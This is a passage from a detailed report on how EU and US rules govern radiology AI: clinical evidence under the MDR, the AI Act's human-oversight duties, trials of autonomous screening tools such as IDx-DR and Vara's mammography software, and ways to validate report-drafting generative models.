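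No European rule requires the maker of a marking tool to run a reader study, although a notified body may well ask for evidence that radiologists read better with the marks.

Some software needs less clinical evidence. MDCG (2020) distinguishes software with its own medical purpose from software that only drives or influences another device, such as image reconstruction inside a scanner. A manufacturer can evaluate the second kind as part of that device. Article 61 also lets a manufacturer rely on bench tests alone if it can justify why clinical data would be inappropriate. An outlining tool that the manufacturer has tested against expert outlines could plausibly qualify, unlike a cancer score. According to Gleiss Lutz, the Commission's proposed reform would go further by expanding the rules on clinical and non-clinical data and encouraging computer modelling and simulation.

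### Borrowing data from an equivalent device

A manufacturer can use clinical data from another company's product if the two are equivalent. Equivalence resembles the American predicate, but it only lets the manufacturer use the other product's data, and the new device still goes through its own assessment.

The test for equivalence is also strict. The two devices must have similar technical characteristics, including their algorithms, and serve the same clinical purpose in a similar population with the same kind of user. The manufacturer needs enough access to the other device's data to prove this. For a class III device, it needs a contract giving it full, continuing access to the other company's technical documentation, and a competitor has little reason to sign one.

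Even with access, equivalence is hard to argue for neural networks, because two networks with the same design can behave differently when trained on different images. The equivalence route is probably most useful to a company updating its own product.

### When a new clinical investigation is necessary

With limited exceptions, the MDR requires a clinical investigation, meaning a study of the device in human subjects, for class III devices. One exception covers modified versions of the manufacturer's own device, if the existing data are sufficient. Another covers a list of well-established device types, which the Commission lengthened in 2026, as NSF's *European Commission Expands MDR Exemptions for Well-Established Implantable and Class III Devices* (2026) reported. A new kind of diagnostic AI would probably not qualify as well established.

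Manufacturers of class IIa and IIb devices need a clinical investigation only if other data can't fill the gaps in their evidence. A company whose software reports normal scans by itself therefore has a lot to gain from a class IIb certificate like ChestLink's.

### What the notified body examines

| Class | Review before sale | New clinical investigation | Public summary of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
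| I | None for most software, because the manufacturer declares conformity itself | Only to fill gaps | No |
| IIa | Quality system, plus the technical file of at least one device per category | Only to fill gaps | No |
| IIb | Quality system, plus the technical file of at least one device per generic group | Only to fill gaps | No |
| III | Quality system, plus the technical file of every device | Expected, with exceptions | Yes |

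The technical file contains the clinical evaluation report. The notified body's reviewers check whether the data support the manufacturer's claims and can ask for more tests.

A generic device group is a set of devices with similar purposes or a common technology. If a company sells five class IIb products that flag findings on chest X-rays, and the notified body treats them as one group, it might review the technical file for one product before issuing the certificate and sample the others in later years. The FDA would normally review each product before sale. European review is probably stricter for a single novel class III product, but American review may be more thorough for the fifth product in a class IIb portfolio.

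Because European law does not list required tests, a European manufacturer can take a new kind of product, such as software that reports normal scans on its own, to a notified body without waiting for a regulator to create a device type for it. But two notified bodies could accept different evidence for similar products, and outsiders would find it hard to tell.

The public can see much less of the evidence in Europe than in the United States. The FDA normally publishes a summary with each clearance, so anyone can look up the number of scans and readers in Qure.ai's American studies. The MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for class III and implantable devices, which excludes most imaging AI. For other devices, the public depends on what the company chooses to publish. Gleiss Lutz notes that under the proposed reform, notified bodies would no longer have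 to validate the summaries still required.

*Guiding AI in radiology* (Kotter, Akinci D’Antonoli and colleagues, 2025), a statement for the European Society of Radiology, recommends peer-reviewed, adequately powered studies at several centres before any clinical AI product gets regulatory approval. European law requires neither peer review nor studies at several centres.

### How the AI Act applies to imaging AI

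The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, adds duties on top of the MDR for "high-risk" systems. Software that is itself a medical device counts as high-risk if a notified body has to assess it under the MDR. Under this rule, *FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act* (2025), a joint document by the MDCG and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board, lists classes IIa, IIb and III as high-risk, but not ordinary class I software. Kotter and colleagues had interpreted the Act too broadly, as covering every product under the MDR.

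A tool's MDR class therefore determines its duties under the AI Act, which does not affect the class itself. If the new Rule 11 moved a tool from class IIa to class I, the tool would no longer need notified body review or be subject to the high-risk duties. A move from IIb to III would not change its AI Act duties. Software that a hospital builds for its own use is also exempt from the high-risk duties if it meets the MDR's conditions for in-house devices, because no notified body assesses it. MDCG has promised further guidance on these tools because of the risks they could pose.

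AI that is only one component of a scanner is harder to classify. It is high-risk if it is a "safety component", but a 2026 amendment narrowed that term to exclude AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance optimisation, unless its failure would endanger health. A manufacturer might describe AI reconstruction as performance optimisation, but a notified body could reasonably treat a reconstruction that hides a tumour as a danger to health.

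### What the Act adds

The MDR mostly covers the data that a company uses to evaluate its device. The AI Act also covers the training data. It requires all the data sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, and the manufacturer must examine them for bias. The Act calls the independent check "testing" and defines "validation data" as data for tuning a model, a usage that IMDRF advises developers to avoid.

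The AI Act sets no minimum accuracy. The manufacturer chooses its metrics and thresholds in advance, tests the software against them, and declares the accuracy in the instructions for use. Hospitals should therefore get figures they can compare with their own results, even if the manufacturer publishes none.

The software must automatically log events throughout its lifetime. For a triage tool, that could mean recording which scans it flagged and when, which would help a hospital investigate a missed case. MDCG also expects the logs to help reveal bias that appears only after release.

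**Human oversight.** The manufacturer must design the software so that people can oversee it while it is in use.

Hospitals must also use the software according to its instructions, assign people to oversee it, keep the logs and report risks they identify.

Companies can cover the requirements of both the MDR and the AI Act in one technical file and one quality system. The notified body that checks MDR compliance also checks AI Act compliance. MDCG confirms that the MDR's sampling rules still apply, so a class IIa or IIb tool may go on sale before anyone outside the company has checked that particular tool against the Act's requirements.

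### The timetable

In December 2025 the Commission proposed to exempt medical devices from most of the Act. The Parliament and the Council rejected that idea in May 2026, and the resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), keeps devices within the Act but gives manufacturers another year. MDCG's FAQ still has the old starting date of 2 August 2027. The current dates are:

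- **2 August 2027:** the Commission's deadline for rules that limit the Act's duties where the MDR already gives equal or better protection
- **28 January 2028:** the deadline for notified bodies working under their MDR designation to apply for designation under the AI Act
- **2 August 2028:** the high-risk duties begin for medical devices
- **2 August 2030:** the deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones.

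The legislators blamed the delay partly on missing technical standards. Companies that follow these standards are presumed to comply with the law. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, updated that month.

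If a company sells one unit of a model before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties until it makes a significant change to the design, unless the 2030 deadline for public authorities applies. In its FAQ, MDCG had taken the stricter view that each unit counts separately. The new rule gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and then put off major improvements, even though the software may need retraining as scanners and patients change.

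### Does the Act forbid software to report alone?

Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, has led to a dispute about autonomous AI. On one reading, a person must be able to check every result, so software could never issue a report that no clinician has seen. On the other, people must supervise the system but not each of its outputs. The 2026 amendments left the article unchanged.

The restrictive reading relies mainly on paragraph 4, which requires that the people who oversee the software be able to decide, "in any particular situation", to "disregard, override or reverse the output". If software clears a mammogram without anyone looking at it, nobody can reverse that result. MDCG's FAQ gives this reading some support, because it describes designing software to allow human intervention in critical decisions, and calling a mammogram normal is arguably one.

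Radiologists' own statements also favour human oversight but don't go as far. Kotter and colleagues write that medical devices need oversight by radiologists or similarly trained experts, but they do not claim that Article 14 bans autonomous reporting. Ungureanu, Matei and Malita (2025) conclude in *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* that the radiologist makes the final decision and must validate the AI's result. Their argument is about who is liable for a mistake, not what a manufacturer may sell.

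More of the text supports the permissive reading. Paragraph 1 requires that people can effectively oversee the *system* while it is in use. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", which would be strange wording if the Act allowed only one level of autonomy. The abilities in paragraph 4 apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

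The best evidence is paragraph 5, which covers remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, and forbids action on a match until at least two people have separately verified it. The legislators required a human check of each result there but not for medical devices. MDCG also gives the example of a highly autonomous surgical robot, whose design should not let a person intervene at critical moments if that would put the patient at risk.

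Even under the permissive reading, someone must be able to notice that the software is failing and stop it. According to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, Vara's class IIb certificate lets its software report clearly normal screening mammograms with no radiologist, and the company presents its monitoring system as this oversight. The system tracks cancer detection and recall rates, and returns a site to full radiologist reading when they leave set limits. But Article 14 requires oversight by people, so much would depend on who sees those rates and what they can do about them. Monitoring average rates also can't reverse an individual wrong all-clear. A manufacturer could meet the part of paragraph 4 on reversing results more convincingly by letting radiologists open any cleared scan and overrule the software.

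MDCG's guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 14 of the AI Act means. The Commission can limit the Act's duties, including those in Article 14, but only where the MDR offers equivalent protection, and the MDR has no comparable article on human oversight. National rules may matter sooner, because some countries' screening guidelines already bar software from clearing mammograms on its own, even if its CE mark permits it.

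## What more must be shown when no clinician reads the image?

When software reports an image without a clinician, nobody checks its report for mistakes, so its manufacturer needs different evidence from the maker of a tool that helps a radiologist. Breast screening is a good example of the range of possible roles, because in Europe two radiologists normally read each mammogram, and software can work alongside both, replace one or replace both.

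| Arrangement | Radiologists per mammogram | If the software misses a cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Software marks or scores while radiologists read | Two | Either radiologist may find it |
| Software sorts mammograms into single and double reading | One or two | At least one radiologist may find it |
| Software acts as the second reader | One | The radiologist may find it |
| Software reports the clearly normal mammograms | None for those, at least one for the rest | Nobody looks, if the software called the mammogram normal |
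| Software reports every mammogram | None | Nobody looks |

IMDRF would call the software in the fourth row conditionally autonomous.

Suppose a tool misses 10 of every 100 cancers, and a radiologist reading the same images would find seven of those 10. Together they miss three. Without the radiologist, all 10 are missed, so the tool's standalone sensitivity becomes a direct measure of patient safety. The radiologist also rejects blurred images and notices diseases nobody was looking for. A manufacturer that removes the radiologist has to replace those checks or show that patients are safe without them.

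The reference standard also matters more, because a radiologist's report cannot reveal a cancer that both the radiologist and the software missed. Long follow-up, or a more thorough examination than the one the software analyzes, can reveal such cancers.

### IDx-DR and diabetic eye disease

IDx-DR was the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine. It checks photographs taken at a primary care practice for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial that supported the authorisation. The manufacturer, IDx, funded the trial, and the FDA advised on its design.

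In 2017 the researchers enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at ten US practices. The people who took the photographs had never photographed an eye and had four hours of training. If the software rejected the images for poor quality, they tried again, and after three failures they dilated the patient's pupils. The software gave one of three results: more than mild retinopathy (which included swelling at the centre of the retina), no more than mild retinopathy, or insufficient image quality.

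For the reference standard, certified photographers took stereoscopic images that covered more than twice as much of the retina as the software's images, along with a scan of the retina's thickness. Three expert readers graded the photographs without seeing the software's result. An outside contractor locked the algorithm before the trial and withheld the results from IDx until the end.

To succeed, the trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The designers had planned for 85% and 82.5%. The software reached a sensitivity of 87.2% (confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and a specificity of 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). Abràmoff and colleagues write that the sensitivity exceeded 85%. The estimate did, but the lower end of its interval did not, so the trial met its success criteria without proving a sensitivity above 85%.

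Of the 581 patients whom the software cleared, 25 had more than mild retinopathy, or about one in 23. Most of the missed cases were less urgent, since the software found 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. Another 33 patients got no result because of poor images, and ten of them had more than mild retinopathy. A practice that treated "insufficient quality" as an all-clear would miss more patients than the sensitivity figure suggests.

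An almost identical version of the software had scored 97% on a set of stored laboratory images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the fall to 87% partly to the stricter reference standard and partly to the inexperienced photographers. A ten-point drop might be tolerable in an assistive tool, because a specialist would catch some of the missed cases. With IDx-DR, no specialist reads the images, so the drop means about four times as many missed patients. This is a good reason to test autonomous software prospectively, with the people who will operate it.

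The main argument for IDx-DR is that the alternative was poor. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations. In three earlier studies that used the same grading scale, ophthalmologists examining the eye directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%. A tool that misses 13% of cases looks good compared with no examination, but the argument is much weaker in a European breast screening programme, where two radiologists already read every image.

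The trial also showed that software built to detect one disease can miss signs of others. It did not flag six patients with an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 with signs that can accompany macular degeneration. IDx never claimed to detect either disease, but a specialist examining those eyes might have noticed these signs.

The FDA authorised IDx-DR through the De Novo route in April 2018 and created a device type for it, section 886.1100, whose special controls follow the trial fairly closely. The manufacturer must test accuracy under the expected conditions of use, provide a training programme for the people who take the images, and show through testing that the training works. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a review, reports that a second product, EyeArt, followed in 2020 and that IDx-DR's manufacturer, unusually, takes on contractual liability for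 its results. In Europe, IDx-DR had a CE mark in class IIa (*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*), one class below the autonomous imaging tools that came later.

### ChestLink and the meaning of "normal"

IDx-DR checks for one disease, but Oxipit's ChestLink, which reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, has to rule out every disease a radiologist would have mentioned.

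A single accuracy figure is hard to interpret for a tool that clears X-rays without a clinician reading them. Suppose a company tests such a tool on 300 abnormal X-rays and it wrongly clears none. By the rule of three, the overall miss rate is probably below 1%. But if only ten of the 300 show a small lung tumour, the miss rate for small tumours could still be as high as 26%. To show a miss rate below 1% for each of 20 serious findings, the company would need about 6,000 abnormal X-rays with no misses.

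Because ChestLink is in class IIb, European law does not require a public summary of its evidence. The Verge reported in 2022 that Oxipit also planned to file with the FDA.

### Vara's certificate

In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara obtained a class IIb certificate for what it calls autonomous triage. At least one radiologist reads every mammogram that the software does not report as clearly normal, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. The certificate covers organised screening but not women with symptoms. Eleven months earlier, Vara (2025) had announced a certificate for its software to act as an independent second reader.

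Vara argues that two unsolved problems had kept anyone from reaching this stage in breast imaging before, and that the accuracy of the algorithms had little to do with it. The problems it names are that software can perform differently with new scanners, workflows and patients, and that the AI Act requires human oversight. Vara's answer to both is ATMON, a monitoring system that tracks each site's operating point, mammography equipment, system health, daily performance, and cancer detection and recall rates, and can return the site to full reading by radiologists. Vara has tracked every clinical case since 2019.

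Vara has good reason to worry that performance may change. When researchers ran Google's mammography AI on live cases at 12 British sites, the data differed enough from their earlier test set that they had to recalibrate the threshold, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. But monitoring can only show whether performance has changed from a known starting point, and the evidence for that starting point comes mainly from one study.

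### What PRAIM tested

That study is PRAIM, described in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025). Vara funded it, as MedTech Dive noted, and employs some of its authors. Between July 2021 and February 2023, 12 German sites screened 463,094 women. The analysis covers 461,818 of them, excluding those with cancelled examinations or missing outcomes.

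Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose whether to use Vara's viewer for it. The viewer tagged clearly unsuspicious mammograms as "normal" in the worklist. Its "safety net" alert appeared only when a radiologist had called a highly suspicious mammogram normal. The alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. A mammogram counted in the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the viewer, and for 59% of that group only one did.

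Screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, a relative increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The safety net led to the detection of 204 cancers. Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group.

These figures are adjusted because some radiologists read the mammograms tagged "normal" in Vara's viewer and then switched to other software for the rest, which left more cancers in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis to adjust for the AI's result and for which radiologists read the mammogram, giving most weight to cases that could plausibly have ended up in either group. Before adjustment the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, and the AI group had the higher recall rate, at 44.5 against 38.4. Several checks supported the adjusted result, including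 a simulated placebo comparison that found almost no difference, but randomisation would have made the adjustment unnecessary.

The Next Web made the most important criticism, that PRAIM tested a different use from the one the certificate allows. PRAIM tested AI-supported double reading, in which two radiologists read even the mammograms that the software had tagged as normal.

Vara does have evidence closer to the approved use, because the software also sorted every mammogram in the study, including those in the control group. It tagged 262,055 of them (56.7%) as normal, and the radiologists found 45 cancers among these, or 1.7 per 10,000, compared with 62 per 10,000 in the whole study. The radiologists recalled 3,067 women from this group, so nearly 99% of those recalls were false alarms. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if no radiologist had read the mammograms tagged normal in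 the AI group, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group and the recall rate 15% lower.

There are three reasons for caution about this calculation:

- **The gain comes from elsewhere.** The higher detection rate comes from using the software on the mammograms that radiologists still read. Clearing the others can only lose cancers that they would have found.
- **The tag may have influenced the readers.** Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged normal and 30 seconds on those with no tag or alert. They found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 tagged mammograms in the AI group but 2.3 in the control group. The numbers are small and the groups were not random, but if the tag made readers less careful, the count of 45 is too low.
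- **The other mammograms had two readers.** Vara's certificate requires only one radiologist for these, so a programme could use the software with less human reading than even the hypothetical version of PRAIM assumed.

Vara also updated its AI models three times during PRAIM, and the version certified in 2026 may well be newer than any tested in the study.

### What MASAI tested

The strongest randomised evidence on AI in breast screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of a different company's product, Transpara. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also helped radiologists find suspicious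 areas.

MASAI measured interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a mammogram that seemed clear. They are the best available sign of what screening misses. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly met its requirement that the upper end stay below 1.20. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

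This is good evidence that one radiologist with AI can safely replace two for most mammograms. It doesn't show that software can replace both, because a radiologist looked at every image.

| | Mammograms the software rates as low risk | The rest | Randomised | Interval cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM as carried out | Two radiologists | Two radiologists | No | Not yet known |
| PRAIM's hypothetical scenario | None | Two radiologists | No | Not yet known |
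| MASAI | One radiologist | Two radiologists | Yes | No worse than standard reading |
| Vara's certificate | None | At least one radiologist | – | – |

A trial that matched the certificate would have to be very large. MASAI passed partly because its AI group happened to have fewer interval cancers. If two ways of reading had the same rate, 1.76 per 1,000, a trial would need about 270,000 women in each group for an 80% chance of meeting the same 20% margin. That size makes it more understandable that a notified body might accept less evidence, although a smaller trial could still rule out a serious problem.

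### How many cancers does the software clear?

Negative predictive value is high for almost any tool when the disease is rare, yet companies that sell software for ruling out disease may be tempted to advertise it. Suppose 600 of 100,000 women have cancer, and a tool labels 60,000 of the 100,000 mammograms normal at random. It would miss about 360 cancers, but about 59,640 of its 60,000 normal results would be correct, a negative predictive value of 99.4%.

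The share of cancers that the software clears is more informative. The random tool clears 60% of them. To show that its software clears fewer than 1%, a manufacturer would need about 300 cancers with no misses, which means screening about 50,000 women. But if the software's true rate were 0.5%, it would have only a 22% chance of missing none of the 300. For an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 1%, the study would need about 2,000 cancers, from more than 330,000 women.

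PRAIM is one of the few studies large enough to test a 1% limit. The software tagged as normal 45 of the 2,881 cancers that the radiologists found, or 1.6%, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.1% to 2.1%, so it would have failed. The 1% limit is debatable, since standard double reading in MASAI missed about a quarter of cancers.

PRAIM's figures imply that, for every 100,000 women screened, clearing the tagged mammograms would miss about 10 cancers that radiologists would have found, but save about 113,000 readings and 660 recalls. Many programmes short of radiologists might accept that trade-off, especially if the software found more cancers in the remaining mammograms. But the missed cancers and the extra detections would occur in different women, so a better average result does not settle whether the misses are acceptable.

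Some women with mammograms tagged normal will have developed cancer before their next screening, and the 1.6% figure does not yet account for these interval cancers. They don't necessarily count against Vara, because two radiologists also cleared these women. Unless the tag influenced the radiologists, standard reading would probably have missed the same cancers. Follow-up will show how often the software's all-clear is wrong, but it can't fully show how much a radiologist would have added.

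Monitoring cannot easily fill this gap once the software works alone. The sites in PRAIM typically screened about 2,000 women a month and found about 12 cancers. If the software began clearing one in ten of those cancers, a site would find about 11 a month, but chance alone moves the monthly count by three or four. A site that tracked only its detection rate would need nearly three years to recognise the change with any confidence. Tracking the share of mammograms that the software clears would reveal some faults within days, such as a new scanner that made every image look suspicious. It would not reveal a fault that changed which mammograms the software cleared but not how many.

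Radiologists could check a random sample of the cleared mammograms, but at PRAIM's rate a sample of 3,000 would contain, on average, about 0.5 cancers that they could find. Vara's announcement gives no figures for ATMON's limits, so outsiders can't judge how quickly ATMON would react.

### Where the FDA stands

The FDA has accepted autonomous diagnosis for diabetic eye disease, but software that rules out disease on a mammogram or chest X-ray would still need the agency to create a new device type or grant premarket approval. The trial of IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease, is the closest precedent for the evidence the agency might want.

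Ridley's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* reports that the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America urged the FDA not to develop routes for autonomous radiology AI yet, including software that identifies normal examinations or rules out critical disease. One of their objections was a lack of research-based criteria for ensuring that such software works across different sites. PRAIM, which covered 12 sites and scanners from five manufacturers, partly addresses this objection for one product, but it does not supply general criteria.

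The FDA argued against Harrison.ai's petition on the grounds that the correct answer for a patient is often unknown when the software gives its output. This argument is stronger when no radiologist is involved. In the same decision, Carey reported, the agency encouraged companies to discuss their plans with it through its Q-Submission programme before submitting.

The FDA revised its guidance on decision-support software in January 2026. ACR's *CMS NCD Updates and Coding Revisions* notes that FDA oversight generally extends to online services that interpret images directly for consumers, where there may be no clinician.

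The FDA has also begun to consider autonomy as a measure of risk. In August 2026 it asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). One of the paper's two risk scales rates how independently the software acts, from giving information, to directing someone's action, to acting under supervision, to acting alone, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The discussion paper proposes no change in policy. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* adds that the paper's ideas for regulating devices before sale appear to fit existing processes, while those for regulating them after release may require new legal powers. Even if the FDA adopted the scale, a conventional image classifier that clears normal scans would probably fall outside the paper's scope.

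## How can software that drafts whole reports be validated?

Software that writes radiology reports uses generative AI, so the FDA's discussion paper covers it. A radiologist still edits and signs each draft, a check that autonomous tools remove. But a draft covers the whole image, and most validation methods test one finding at a time.

Some drafting tools work only from text. The researcher Bill Lotter told Carey, in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, that software that turns a radiologist's own findings into a summary with a diagnostic recommendation may fall outside device rules under the FDA's January 2026 guidance. Other tools collect results from separate image-analysis products. HOPPR's Presto, on sale since June 2026, takes findings from AI models that the practice has selected and puts them into the radiologist's template, according to Imaging Technology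 News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026).

Image-to-text models analyse the scan itself, sometimes alongside earlier scans and the patient's history, and write the report. Companies cannot sell them in the United States until the FDA authorises them (Palmer, 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*). They are the hardest type of report-drafting software to validate, and the rest of this section is about them.

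### Why single-finding tests break down

A conventional pneumothorax tool produces a score, and its manufacturer picks the threshold for a positive result. An image-to-text model writes "no pneumothorax" or "possible small pneumothorax", or doesn't mention pneumothorax. Without a score, the manufacturer can't plot an ROC curve or easily adjust the model to miss fewer cases while accepting a few more false alarms. The manufacturer also needs a rule for hedged wording, because counting "possible" as a positive result raises sensitivity and lowers specificity.

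False alarms also add up as a model checks for more findings. Suppose it checks for 50, with a specificity of 98% for each. If the errors are independent, only 36% of normal X-rays will get a draft with no false finding (0.98⁵⁰). Raising that share to 95% would require a specificity of about 99.9% for every finding. Sham Sokka of the imaging company DeepHealth told Palmer that report generation has to be highly specific, whereas developers of older tools mostly concentrated on sensitivity.

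A sentence can also be wrong in more ways than an alert can. It can put a nodule in the wrong lung, give the wrong size, or call a growing tumour stable. Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten drafting models, told Palmer that they are generally weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely.

As with tools that clear normal X-rays, one overall figure can hide a serious weakness. AuntMinnie's *Aidoc files FDA submission for multitriage device* reports that Aidoc's triage software for abdominal CT had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 98% across the many conditions it covers. A tool that caught 99% of 900 common abnormalities but only 79% of 100 rare ones would also have an overall sensitivity of 97%.

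### How many cases do 50 findings need?

Suppose the rarest of the 50 findings occurs once in 2,000 examinations. The usual sample-size formula, with an expected sensitivity of 90%, gives these totals for that finding alone:

| Goal for the rarest finding | Positive cases | Consecutive examinations |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate sensitivity to within ten percentage points | 35 | 70,000 |
| Estimate it to within five points | 139 | 278,000 |
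| Have an 80% chance of proving it is above 85% | About 360 | 720,000 |
| Have an 80% chance of proving this for all 50 findings | About 880 | 1.76 million |

The last row is so large because the manufacturer has to pass all 50 tests. If each test has an 80% chance of success and the results are independent, the chance of passing all of them is about 1 in 70,000. For an 80% chance of passing them all, each test needs a success rate of about 99.6%.

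Enriching the test set with positive cases greatly reduces the number of scans needed. With 139 positive cases for each finding, the company needs at most 6,950 positive scans, and fewer if some scans show several findings. Experts still have to label them, and the company has to find scans that show the rare findings. It can search old reports, but that finds only the cases a radiologist noticed, so the test set may be too easy.

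A smaller consecutive sample provides very little information about rare findings. In 10,000 examinations, the company would expect five cases of the rarest finding. Even if the model caught all five, its true miss rate for that finding could be as high as 45%.

Louis Blankemeier, who runs the drafting company Cognita, told Palmer that testing every finding would be "infeasible". A workable compromise might be to test the most dangerous findings one by one and the rest in groups. The labelling would then need to list the individually tested findings, because a good result for a group proves little about any one finding in it. The company would also have to stop the model from writing about untested findings, or measure how often it does so.

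### What has reached the FDA

A company can still get a foundation model cleared under the existing rules by claiming a narrow role for it. In September 2026 the FDA cleared DeepHealth's Chest XRay, which runs on a foundation model trained on large volumes of chest X-rays. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), the clearance covers a marking tool (CADe) for nodules, consolidation, abnormalities of the central chest, and abnormalities of the pleural space such as pneumothorax. DeepHealth therefore had to validate only these four categories, however broad the underlying model.

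Software that drafts reports has not reached that stage. Three companies have announced Breakthrough Device Designations for it: Cognita in March 2026, Aidoc in June and Harrison.ai in November. Cognita's parent company, Mosaic Clinical Technologies, describes Cognita's designation as the first for generative AI in radiology.

The designation gives a company's later submissions priority, but a device must still meet the usual standards for safety and effectiveness before the FDA authorises it, according to FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program*. A company can apply at any time before its marketing submission, so the designation may come before the main validation study. By 30 June 2026 the FDA had granted 1,320 designations and authorised 210 of the devices, or 16%. Many of the others are still in development.

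Designations can also be narrower than the product. Aidoc (2026) states that its designation for First Read covers four life-threatening findings, while a spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the software should report on more than 100 (*Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, 2026). Palmer reported that some American radiology practices already use these tools in research studies that ethics boards have approved.

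### Scoring the draft itself

Developers often score drafts by how closely the wording matches a radiologist's report. This is easy but can mislead, because "no pneumothorax" and "pneumothorax" have opposite meanings but differ by only one word. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Volumetric Radiology AI in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* that fluent text does not show that a model has interpreted the image faithfully.

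A better test compares the draft with something more reliable than another reading of the same X-ray. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied emergency patients who had a chest X-ray and a CT scan on the same day. Three thoracic radiologists rated reports from five models and from the original radiologists without knowing who or what had written each one. This design can reveal findings that both the software and the original radiologist missed.

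Evaluators can also count errors per report. They usually separate omissions (relevant findings the draft leaves out) from commissions (findings it invents), and mark which errors are clinically significant. Errors look rarer when counted per sentence than per report. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists judged 97.4% of the AI's sentences and 97.7% of the original radiologists' sentences to be free of errors, but 12.3% of the AI's reports and 11.0% of the originals contained at least one wrong sentence. These figures don't include omissions.

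Clinical significance is a matter of judgement, and radiologists often judge it differently from the people who design the test. *RadMatch* (2026) planted errors in reports, all meant to be clinically significant. Four radiologists then checked the reports and logged 1,582 errors, but called only 29% of them significant. They considered 71% of the invented findings harmless, often because the finding was benign. A manufacturer therefore needs to define "significant" before the study and have more than one radiologist apply the definition.

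### Testing the radiologist and the draft together

The signed report is the one that affects patients, so the most useful measure is the number of errors left after the radiologist edits the draft. Suppose eight of every 100 drafts contain a significant error, and radiologists writing unaided make such an error in three of every 100 reports. If they introduce no new errors while editing, they have to correct at least five of the eight drafts to match their unaided error rate. A reader study can measure this by including drafts with known errors and counting how many errors remain in the final reports. Planted errors should be rare, or readers will check more carefully than they would in the clinic.

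Companies have so far mostly publicised speed and potential gains in detection. According to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, showing readers a draft cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study (confidence interval 43% to 54%). In a separate internal test of 14 findings, the drafts contained an average of 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. That is encouraging, but patients would benefit only if radiologists accepted those findings. Neither number measures how many of the drafts' errors radiologists would fail to correct.

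The largest prospective evaluation described here, *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025), took place in a 12-hospital American health system. It compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported using AI drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported earlier without them. Average documentation time fell from 189 to 160 seconds, or 15.5%. A control group that didn't use the drafts showed no such change over the same period, so a general speed-up is an unlikely explanation.

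Radiologists still changed, added or deleted a number of words equal to 31% of the draft's length for a typical chest X-ray, and 63% for other X-rays.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Colleagues reviewed 800 reports, half from each period, without knowing which had started as drafts, and found no significant difference. But if 5% of reports in each half contained a serious error, the margin of error on the difference would be about three percentage points either way, so the review could easily miss a rise to 7%. Radiologists later corrected 17 of the reports written with drafts and 16 of the earlier ones, which is reassuring only about errors that somebody noticed. The study was also not randomised, and radiologists may have chosen to use the drafts on easier X-rays.

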